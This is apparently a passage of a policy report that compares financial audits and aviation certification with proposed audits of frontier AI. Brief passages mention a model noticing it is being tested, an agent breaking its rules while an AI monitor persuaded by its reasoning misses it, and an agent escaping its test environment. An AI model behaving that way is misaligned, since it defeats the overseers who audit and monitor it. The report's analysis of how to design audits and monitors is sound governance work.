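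A clean audit opinion offers "reasonable" assurance, which is high but not absolute. A cheaper review, based mostly on questions and comparisons, offers "limited" assurance, meaning the reviewer says only that nothing came to their attention to suggest a material error. Legal 500's *PCAOB Proposes Update Rules Related To Auditor Comfort Letters* (2026) describes similar wording, called negative assurance, in letters that auditors write when a company sells new shares or bonds. American auditors can give negative assurance on later changes in the figures only for a date less than 135 days after the last period they audited or reviewed. Some kinds of financial assurance are therefore time-limited, as the proposed frontier AI audits would be.

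### What carries over to AI

| Audit of accounts | Nearest AI equivalent | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts | System cards and risk reports | Accounting standards fix the contents of accounts, while developers still choose much of what a system card covers |
| Managers' signed letter | Signed statements about tests and training runs | A close match, and just as weak as evidence on its own |
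| Internal controls | Release reviews, monitoring of agents, protection of model weights | A fairly close match, but a model may notice that someone is testing the controls |
| Samples of transactions | Samples of logs, past decisions and model answers | A single dangerous answer can matter, however rare it is |
| Materiality | The size of a risk or change worth reporting | Nobody has an agreed unit |
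| Opinion | Audit report | Nobody has an agreed standard for "fair" or "safe" |

Of the methods used in financial auditing, tests of internal controls apply best to AI. An auditor could pick 60 occasions on which the developer's rules called for a safety review and check whether each review took place. The calculation is the same as for the approved sales.

They are much less helpful for a model's answers. If a safeguard fails once in 10,000 attempts, 60 random prompts have only a 0.6% chance of revealing the fault. Attackers choose their prompts deliberately and need only one that works. Financial auditors have a milder version of this problem with fraud, because dishonest managers know where auditors usually look.

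The biggest difference between financial and AI audits is that accountants can measure almost everything in money. If a company overstates its sales by $3 million and understates its costs by $2 million, its reported profit is $5 million too high, and the auditor can compare that with the materiality limit. An AI auditor might find that a developer's monitoring misses 5% of break-in attempts, that one safety review was three weeks late, and that the model helps with 2% of requests about dangerous chemicals. The auditor has no way to add these up or tell whether together they exceed a limit.

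Some figures in a company's accounts, such as expected losses on loans, are largely guesses, though stating them in money can make them look precise. Accountants have rules for making these guesses and can usually check them against what happened a year or two later, but nobody can do the same check for the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

Compute accounting is the part of an AI audit most like a financial one. Chip-days can be totalled, and an auditor could check the total against cloud companies' and chip suppliers' own records of what a developer rented or bought. For claims about dangerous abilities, an AI auditor would do better to describe each finding separately than to give one overall opinion. The proposed AI Assurance Levels could still indicate how deep the audit went, and a short AAL-1 audit would suit the cautious wording of limited assurance.

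### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, was one of the largest companies in the United States by revenue when it collapsed in December 2001. It had moved debts and losses into partnerships that it left out of its accounts, some of them run by its finance chief. A month before the collapse, it cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by almost $600 million.

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had given the company clean opinions throughout. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001 Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. The next month, after Enron complained, Andersen removed Carl Bass, an in-house specialist who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, from its Enron work.

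Andersen's audit fee alone gave it a strong reason to keep Enron happy, although the consulting fees became the symbol of the scandal. A ban on consulting would have removed only about half of what Enron paid the firm.

Andersen's staff had also destroyed Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it soon stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm. Its collapse left only four large audit firms, so regulators now have to think hard before shutting down another. They would face the same problem with AI evaluators, of which there are even fewer.

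### The Sarbanes–Oxley Act and the PCAOB

Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in July 2002. Its main changes were:

- The chief executive and finance chief must personally certify the accounts, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones.
- A committee of independent board members hires the auditor and sets the fee. The White House accord borrows part of this idea by having a board committee receive the AI auditor's reports.
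- Auditors may not sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.
- The partner in charge of an audit must hand over after five years, although the firm can stay.
- Managers must assess their internal controls every year, and at larger companies the auditor must check them too.
- A new nonprofit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), registers, inspects and disciplines the auditors of listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, supervises it.

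The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose some audits, mostly the riskier ones, and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The firm can respond to a draft report before the PCAOB publishes the final one. Listed companies and brokers pay for the inspections through a levy, so the inspectors do not depend on fees from the firms they inspect.

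The deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The figures below come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
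| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Across all firms, the rate fell from nearly half in 2023 (Bloomberg Law, *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams*, 2025) to 38% in 2024 and 23% in 2025 (Jha, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, 2026).

Inspectors pick risky audits on purpose, so these rates do not mean that a quarter of American companies publish false accounts. The PCAOB (2026) also points out in its report on Deloitte that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the accounts were materially wrong. An auditor can reach the right answer without doing enough work to support it. Still, the high rates at some firms after more than two decades of inspections suggest that auditors cut corners fairly often, even when they know that inspectors may check their work.

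#### Whether the improvement is real

EY attributes its 5% rate to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the four largest firms' improvement at 1 in 14,000, and suggests that the inspectors may have become more lenient. Since President Trump returned to office, the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the board's budget and staff. The board can also remove findings from a draft report without the public knowing.

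Other evidence is mixed. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's disciplinary cases fell from 51 in 2024 to 37 in 2025 and that its fines halved. But the deficiency rate at the large networks' foreign firms rose from 24% to 26%, which counts against a general softening. Smaller American firms also improved a great deal, so favours to the four largest firms cannot be the whole explanation. Outsiders cannot settle the question because the law keeps most of the process secret. If an AI equivalent published how many findings its board removed and why, outsiders would at least know when to be suspicious.

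The PCAOB cannot publish its criticisms of a firm's quality control if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months, according to its report on KPMG (PCAOB, 2026). The promise of secrecy gives firms a reason to act quickly, and a similar rule could work for security flaws at an AI developer.

Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* reports that the PCAOB's chairman now wants inspectors to look less at individual audits and more at firms' quality control systems. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the PCAOB has also proposed dropping a rule that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate those systems. A body overseeing AI auditors should be wary of copying this approach. Without agreed methods, an AI audit firm could have excellent procedures and still run poor tests, and an inspector would notice only by redoing some of the work.

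### Wirecard: failure after reform

Other countries also tightened their rules after Enron. By 2016 Germany had a public supervisor of auditors, and EU rules restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to listed clients and required those clients to change audit firms periodically. These measures did not prevent the collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company that joined the country's main share index in 2018. Its auditor, EY, had given it clean opinions for about a decade before Wirecard admitted in June 2020 that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. The company filed for insolvency within days.

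Asking a bank to confirm a client's balance is one of the simplest procedures in auditing. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY did not get confirmation from the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of Wirecard's cash, and relied instead on documents from Wirecard and a trustee. EY said the fraud was elaborate. In 2023 the German audit supervisor fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years.

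German officials had warnings too. After the Financial Times reported suspicions of fraud in early 2019, the financial regulator banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares for two months and filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists.

The most useful lesson for AI audits is to get evidence from someone other than the client. An auditor who wants to know how much computing power a developer used should ask the developer's cloud provider directly, rather than accept a copy of the bill from the developer.

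The Wirecard case also shows how much an auditor's refusal can matter. The fraud ended when EY declined to sign the 2019 accounts, because lenders could then cancel about €2 billion of loans to the company. An AI developer that failed to get a clean audit report today would probably not lose any loans as a result.

### Who pays the auditor

Sarbanes–Oxley moved the choice of auditor from managers to a board committee, but the company still pays the auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives. Three former SEC chairmen had told Congress that companies should have to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it.

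The usual defence of this arrangement is that auditors need a good reputation, so a firm with a thousand clients would be foolish to risk all of them to please one. Andersen took that risk anyway, perhaps because the partners who handled Enron had more to lose from Enron's departure than the firm as a whole did. The defence is weaker still for AI evaluators, because each has only a few possible clients.

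Credit ratings may be a closer comparison. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and the seller usually pays for the grade. Before the 2008 crisis, a few banks sold most of the complicated mortgage-backed bonds. They could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous, and an agency that annoyed a bank could lose that bank's future business. A frontier AI developer that releases several models a year has similar power over an evaluator.

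Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of the effect. One compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that sellers paid and an agency that investors paid, and found that the ratings differed most where the seller-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. The other found that, within one agency, the staff who monitored existing ratings judged complex bonds more accurately than the more commercially minded rating team.

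In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to new complex bonds, rather than letting issuers choose them. The final law required only a study, and the SEC never created the board.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when auditors no longer depend on their clients comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting factories there must choose and pay an outside auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and send a report to the state regulator.

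The system had good safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their licence. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, well below the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors were probably making up their numbers.

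Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues took 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks. The auditors knew about these "backchecks" but not when they would happen.
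- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned more.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to some factories audited under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for soot and dust, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

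The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement is unlikely to be due only to more honest auditors joining the experiment.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than at the others (a standard deviation measures how much readings vary). The improvement was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations but remained statistically significant.

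The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot isolate the effect of the pooled money. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues think the changes reinforced one another. For instance, if auditors are paid from a pool but the factory still picks them, they can still win work by being lenient.

### Pooled money for AI evaluators

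This is a serious problem for the simplest plans to pool funding for AI evaluators, such as the one Anthropic has endorsed. If companies paid into a common fund but each still chose its own evaluator, a lenient evaluator would get more work than a strict one. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but it still needs developers to give it access. The Gujarat results therefore provide much stronger support for the Californian experts' idea of having officials assign auditors than for pooling alone.

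Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat. The experiment could draw on dozens of similar audit firms, but only a few organisations can assess a frontier model, and they specialise in different risks. Officials could at least rotate the work among those qualified to assess each risk. They would also need to give the assigned evaluator a legal right of access.

Backchecks would work for some parts of an AI audit. A second team could check whether a safety review took place, whether the developer left out a bad test result, or how many chips were running in June. But paying evaluators to match a second team's estimate of a model's abilities would be a mistake. In Gujarat, both teams measured the same pollutant with the same instruments, whereas two teams estimating how well a model can hack may disagree because one has found a better method. A bonus for agreement would penalize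 that team.

The money should be easy to find. A fund that paid for an annual $1 million AAL-2 audit of each of ten developers, and for a second team to repeat a fifth of the work, would need about $12 million a year. If the ten developers had a combined annual revenue of $100 billion, a 0.012% levy on that revenue would cover it.

Insurers are another possible source of money. Brundage and colleagues argue that insurers have strong financial reasons to want accurate estimates of risk. The argument is convincing for ordinary losses, but an insurer's loss is capped at the policy limit, so an insurer that covers $500 million of damage has no direct financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $1 trillion.

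More honest reports will not reduce risk by themselves. Factories in Gujarat had reason to fear an accurate report, because in the year before the experiment the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them at least once. A pooled fund for AI evaluators would have much less effect if bad reports had no consequences.

### Shared accounting and auditing standards

Even with money as a common unit, two countries' accounting rules can give very different results for the same company. In 1993 Daimler-Benz became the first German company to list its shares in New York. For that year it correctly reported a profit of 615 million marks under German rules and a loss of about 1.8 billion marks under American ones.

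In 1973, accountants from nine countries set up a committee to write international accounting standards. Wide adoption began only in 2005, when the EU required listed companies to use them. More than 140 countries and territories now require these standards, known as IFRS, for most listed companies.

Several of the largest economies have not fully adopted International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). The United States keeps its own standards for American companies, but since 2007 it has let foreign companies listed there use IFRS without converting their figures to American standards. China and India have national standards that follow IFRS closely but differ in places. Japan lets companies choose between IFRS and other standards.

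A separate set of international standards covers how auditors do their work, and most countries use or adapt it. American auditors of listed companies follow the PCAOB's rules instead. In 2026 the PCAOB asked for comments on aligning its rules with the international standards, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026).

The accountants took a discouraging 32 years to get from a committee to wide adoption. But their history also shows that common standards can be useful even if the United States does not adopt them. European investors can still compare French and Korean companies, and the United States eventually accepted foreign companies' accounts based on rules it would not adopt for its own. It might also accept foreign AI test reports based on standards it has not adopted.

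### American inspectors in China

Many Chinese companies sell shares in New York, and their auditors often work in mainland China or Hong Kong. American law requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect those auditors. The PCAOB inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, but China blocked its inspections for more than a decade. In 2009 China restricted access to audit documents on national security grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress*. The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013, but the PCAOB still could not inspect the auditors fully.

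In 2020, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. If China obstructed inspections for three years in a row, the companies concerned could no longer trade on American markets. Congress later cut the period to two years.

In August 2022 the two sides signed an agreement that, according to the PCAOB (2022), gave it complete access on paper. The PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect. Its inspectors could see complete working papers, keep what they needed, and interview anyone involved in the audits. An SEC fact sheet, quoted in the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Statement on Potential Delisting of Chinese Companies*, adds that nobody may redact the documents "for any reason". Illinois officials will have less access to US companies' AI audit reports than this agreement gave the PCAOB to Chinese audits.

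The PCAOB sent inspectors within weeks. In December 2022 it announced that it had received complete access, and its chair at the time credited the threat of delisting, according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms*. The first inspections covered eight audits by two firms and found serious deficiencies in seven of the audits.

The agreement is still in force, but some Americans doubt that it works. In July 2025 two Republican committee chairmen warned of significant gaps in oversight (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Scott Demand Answers from SEC and PCAOB on Chinese Companies’ Access*, 2025). In February 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, told senators that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026). In October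 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, where he watched inspections in Shanghai and met senior officials in Beijing. It was the first such visit by a head of the PCAOB, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026).

So the United States and China can agree to intrusive inspections of private companies, even when one side has cited national security. But China had a strong commercial reason to give way, because hundreds of its companies stood to lose their American listings. A Chinese AI developer whose investors and customers are in China would not face that threat. Model weights are also far more sensitive than most companies' audit papers, and an American developer would be just as reluctant to show them to Chinese inspectors.

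## Aviation certification

An airliner may not carry passengers until a regulator has approved its design, whereas a financial auditor checks accounts for a year that is already over. Airlines made 38 million flights in 2025 and had four fatal accidents, according to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. Deaths still rose from 296 to 387, because a single crash killed 260 people. People who want governments to approve AI models before release often point to aviation's safety record.

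### How an airliner gets its certificate

An American company that designs a new airliner applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate, which approves the design. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases. Early on, the company and the FAA agree on the certification basis, the list of rules that the design must meet. If the design has a feature that the rules do not cover, such as an unusual kind of battery, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The FAA's *Order 8110.112* (2010) explains that the two sides record difficult questions and how they settled them in "issue papers", which also help the FAA keep its position consistent.

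The company then proposes a means of compliance for each rule, such as a calculation, an inspection or a test. Before the company produces the results, the FAA decides whether the method would be convincing. Otherwise the company could try several methods and submit the one it passed.

Next the company builds prototypes, and FAA inspectors check that they match the drawings. The company submits its safety analysis and test data, and the FAA authorises and oversees official flight tests. If the design meets every rule in the certification basis, the FAA issues the type certificate.

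The factory needs a separate production certificate, because manufacturing errors can make a well-designed aircraft dangerous. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an almost new Boeing 737 MAX 9 over Oregon. Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place, an error that no design review would have found. AI has a similar problem when a developer deploys a different model from the one it submitted for testing.

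The FAA continues to oversee an aircraft after it enters service. Manufacturers and airlines must report certain failures, and the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or ground every aircraft of a type. The manufacturer also needs approval for design changes, which the FAA's *Order 8110.4C* (2005) classifies as major or minor.

### One in a billion

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failures by their worst effect and gives a maximum probability for each group.

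| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The last figure comes from British work on Concorde in the 1960s. Officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so they set a limit of 1 in 10 million per flight hour for all of Concorde's systems combined. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the limit equally among them, which gave 1 in a billion for each. The number 100 was a convenient guess, but the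 FAA has kept the resulting limit because aircraft designed under it have been acceptably safe.

Engineers turn the limit into requirements on parts by working backwards from the loss of an aircraft. Suppose an aircraft is lost only if a main part and its backup both fail. In figures from an FAA example, the main part fails once in 10 million hours. The backup fails four times in a million hours, but nobody notices until mechanics inspect it every 1,000 hours. By then there is a 0.4% chance that it has failed. The chance of losing both in a given hour is 10<sup>-7</sup> × 0.004, or 4 in 10 billion, which is within the limit.

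The design still breaks another rule, that the chance of such a hidden failure should not exceed 0.1%. The manufacturer could find a backup that fails a quarter as often, or require an inspection every 250 hours.

This arithmetic works only if the two failures are independent. If one leak can disable both parts, multiplying their probabilities greatly underestimates the chance that both fail. With very narrow exceptions, the FAA therefore also forbids designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

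Engineers could not confirm by test flights alone that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, as the limit requires. To show this with 95% confidence, they would need about three billion flight hours without the failure, which would take a single aircraft about 340,000 years of continuous flight.

Software needs a different approach because it doesn't wear out at a known rate. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems can be impossible, and relies on "development assurance". Under this process, the developer writes down what the software must do, checks that these requirements are complete and correct, and shows that the software meets them. The process is stricter when a fault would have worse effects. *DO-178*, an industry standard, sets out the details.

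*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certification for AI, says there is no recorded airliner crash attributed to a failure in software developed under *DO-178*. But software can do exactly what its requirements say and still help cause a crash if the requirements are wrong, as they were in the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Why nobody can calculate such a figure for a general-purpose model

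*Bounding the Black Box* is right that AI rules lack a measurable threshold like the FAA's "one in a billion". But putting that number into an AI law would not help, because a general-purpose model lacks several things that an aircraft has.

One difference between certifying an airliner and auditing a frontier AI model is that the airliner has a defined job. The FAA knows the speeds, altitudes and weather in which it will fly, and can list the ways it could crash. A general-purpose model may be used for tasks as different as translating a menu and rewriting a bank's software. Its developer can list some dangerous failures but has no good way to tell how many are missing.

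AI also has no natural unit of use like the flight hour. If a service answers a billion requests a day, a failure rate of one in a billion means about one failure a day. Counting every request equally would also be misleading, because an agent that works on one request for a week has many more chances to do harm than a chatbot answering a question.

The failure rates of two safeguards can be multiplied only if their failures are independent. Suppose an agent tries to break its rules in one task out of 10,000, and an AI monitor misses one attempt in 100. If the failures are independent, one task in a million ends in an undetected violation. But the monitor may be built on a similar model and find the agent's reasoning persuasive, as happened with the AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation. If it misses half of the attempts, one task in 20,000 ends in an undetected violation.

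The FAA's definition of outside events that threaten an aircraft excludes sabotage, but a failure rate for AI would have to account for people trying to make the model fail.

The prospects are better for machine learning that performs a narrow function inside an aircraft. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) tries to link the kind of safety target the FAA sets to a component's measured performance, although the industry was still writing its guidelines for such components.

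Aviation regulators also manage risks they cannot quantify. The FAA does not think it feasible to calculate how often pilots make mistakes, so it asks manufacturers to show that a crew would notice a warning and have time to respond. It could not define suitable scenarios for evacuations, so it requires particular design features for emergency exits and lighting instead of a failure rate. An AI regulator could do the same, for example by requiring more than one safeguard to prevent an agent from causing a catastrophe.

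### The rules between countries

Airliners cross borders, so governments need a reason to trust each other's approvals. The Chicago Convention of 1944 sets the basic rules, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which has 193 member states, adopts the accompanying standards. National authorities put those standards into law and enforce them.

A state that cannot or does not want to meet a standard may depart from it, but must notify ICAO of the difference. This makes it easier for states to agree on a standard, but a departure can have consequences, because states have to recognise each other's certificates for individual aircraft only if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. So a French airliner can land in Brazil without a Brazilian inspection of its design, but Brazil could refuse an aircraft certified under weaker rules.

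Before European airlines can register a new Boeing model, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has to validate the American type certificate. Airbus models go through the same process in the United States. Under a bilateral agreement in force since 2011, each regulator relies on much of the other's work and concentrates on new or unusual features. This saves both of them much duplicated work, but it also means that one can accept the other's mistakes.

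### How ICAO audits governments

ICAO audits governments; it does not certify aircraft or audit manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus. Since 1999 it has checked whether each state has the laws, regulations, inspectors and procedures to oversee aviation. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* describes a standard list of questions in eight areas, including airworthiness, airports and accident investigation. If a state cannot produce enough evidence on a question, ICAO issues a finding and the state's score falls. A state with satisfactory answers to 420 of 600 applicable questions, for instance, would score 70%.

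The world average was 67.71% at the end of 2024, according to ICAO (2025), and rose to 69% in 2025. States scored lowest on accident investigation, at 56%, and on fixing the safety problems they had identified, at 57%. They also scored poorly on inspections and qualified staff. Many governments therefore have adequate rules but struggle to apply them.

A country's score can change quickly. Logistafrica's *Nigeria* reports that the country's score rose from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% in April 2026. The second score came from a validation mission, which mainly checks whether a state has corrected problems found earlier, so it is good evidence of those corrections but does not reflect a full reassessment.

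ICAO also flags "significant safety concerns". Nine were unresolved at the end of 2024, in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. Such a concern is about the state's oversight and does not necessarily mean that a particular airline or aircraft is unsafe, according to ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*. ICAO publishes safety scores for each country but keeps serious concerns about aviation security, such as protection against attacks, on a secure portal.

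The programme is slow. ICAO carried out only 20 audits and related activities in 2025, and governments postponed seven, according to its *USOAP Insight* (2026). ICAO recorded 2,862 findings that year and closed 985. A senior official told the newsletter that ICAO needs to explore time limits on old results. Brundage and colleagues want to solve the same problem of outdated results in AI audits by giving findings an expiry date.

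ICAO cannot fine a state or ground its airlines, so enforcement is left to other governments. After ICAO raised a concern about Thailand in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding new flights, which gave the Thai government a financial reason to improve its oversight.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017 as an amendment to a certificate it first issued in 1967. The MAX had larger engines, which changed how it handled at steep angles, so Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* describes how faulty data from a single sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

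#### What the FAA left to Boeing

The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees check designs on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to check them all itself. These employees remain on the manufacturer's payroll, so even honest ones have a conflict of interest. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

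The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* cites a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who responded, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, but the survey was Boeing's own.

The committee also found that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", Axios reports. One such dispute, which did not involve MCAS, was about protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris.

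#### What Boeing did not disclose

In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. The committee found that Boeing did not share the test result with the FAA, although four of the employees acting on the FAA's behalf knew about it.

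In 2016 Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move the tail surface by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, and could operate at lower speeds. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about these changes when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual. Boeing had a commercial reason to make the MAX seem as much like older 737s as possible, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

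Boeing assumed that pilots would correct an MCAS malfunction in normal flight in time, so it classified the malfunction as "major". If Boeing had classified it as catastrophic, the FAA's rule that no single failure may have catastrophic results would have ruled out relying on one sensor. The calculations in the safety analysis could not make up for a wrong classification, and an AI developer that misjudged the worst its model could do would have the same problem.

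After the first crash, the FAA let the MAX keep flying and issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond. Good Morning America reports that the FAA estimated the fleet could have more than 15 fatal crashes over its life of about 45 years if nobody changed MCAS. If the fleet flew 650 million hours in that time, 15 crashes would be about 23 times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

#### How other regulators responded

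China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash. Europe followed on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. Regulators that had accepted the FAA's approval two years earlier would not rely on its finding that the repaired aircraft was safe, and several carried out their own reviews. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. EASA followed ten weeks later, Canada added a cockpit procedure that the FAA did not require, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023.

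The US-EU agreement survived, but EASA has since examined American designs more closely. This scrutiny was probably the strongest penalty the FAA suffered, because its certificates lose much of their value to Boeing if other countries won't accept them.

#### The 2020 reform

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and manufacturers may not interfere with their work. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information, including details of software that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. When they seek to amend an airliner's certificate, they must list all the new systems and changes they know about in a single document at the start, according to the legal notes on CustomsMobile. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA follows another of the act's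 instructions and asks for clear documentation of how long pilots would take to respond to a failure.

The FAA continues to delegate certification work to manufacturers. Whistleblowers later told the Senate Commerce Committee that FAA offices were still short of staff and that the risk of undue pressure remained. An AI regulator would be even more tempted to delegate, because developers employ so many of the people who understand the models.

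### What advocates would borrow for AI

#### A licence before release

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) argues that AI has nothing like an airworthiness certificate, because audits produce reports rather than permission to operate. It proposes an authorisation stating whether a system may operate for a given purpose in a given country. Tying permission to a purpose would make testing much easier, because the system would have a defined job. This approach would work well for CV-sorting software but less well for a general-purpose model with thousands of uses. A licence for release would also come too late for models that a developer already uses internally.

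*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) makes the more modest proposal that AI developers state their claims, and the evidence each one needs, before they deploy a high-stakes system. In aviation the applicant has to show that a design is fit to fly, while AI developers may usually deploy a system until something goes wrong. Stating claims and evidence first is close to agreeing on the means of compliance in advance, and developers could start now. If Anthropic had agreed on its staff survey's questions with METR beforehand, METR could have objected to the missing answer option before anyone relied on the results.

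#### Reports of incidents and near misses

*Beyond Training* (2026) finds aviation most useful as a model for incident reporting. Aviation accepts that failures will happen and invests heavily in learning from each one, a commitment AI governance has not yet made. The paper also warns against letting one organisation hold several roles.

Since 1976, pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers in the United States have been able to send confidential reports of mistakes to NASA rather than to the FAA, which enforces the rules. NASA removes their names and publishes the lessons. Someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid an FAA penalty. An AI version could let a developer's staff report, without first asking the company's lawyers, that an agent had escaped its test environment. After the dismissals at OpenAI, employees may well want such a channel. It would need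 an exception for serious or deliberate wrongdoing, as the aviation system has.

#### An ICAO for AI

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) presents ICAO as an example of how international standards can work when states enforce them at home and an outside body audits the states. For AI, such a body would check whether a government had a law on frontier AI, enough qualified inspectors and a way to make developers fix problems. It would not need to see model weights, which removes one of the biggest obstacles to international inspection. The United States and China both lend staff to ICAO's audit programme, so there is some precedent for cooperation.

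The United States would probably do badly in such an audit, because it has no federal law requiring audits of frontier developers. It could also refuse to take part, since the Trump administration opposes global governance of AI. Some researchers have suggested that states could ban imports of goods made with AI from countries that fail an audit. A similar threat worked on Thailand because other countries could manage without new Thai flights, but they would find it much harder to give up the most capable AI models.

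The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argues that AI's problems and the organisations involved are too varied for a single institution. ICAO's example partly supports this, since it covers only civil aviation and leaves certification to national authorities. Much of the objection would not apply to an AI body with an equally narrow task, such as auditing how governments oversee frontier developers.

### Whether AI is too different from aircraft

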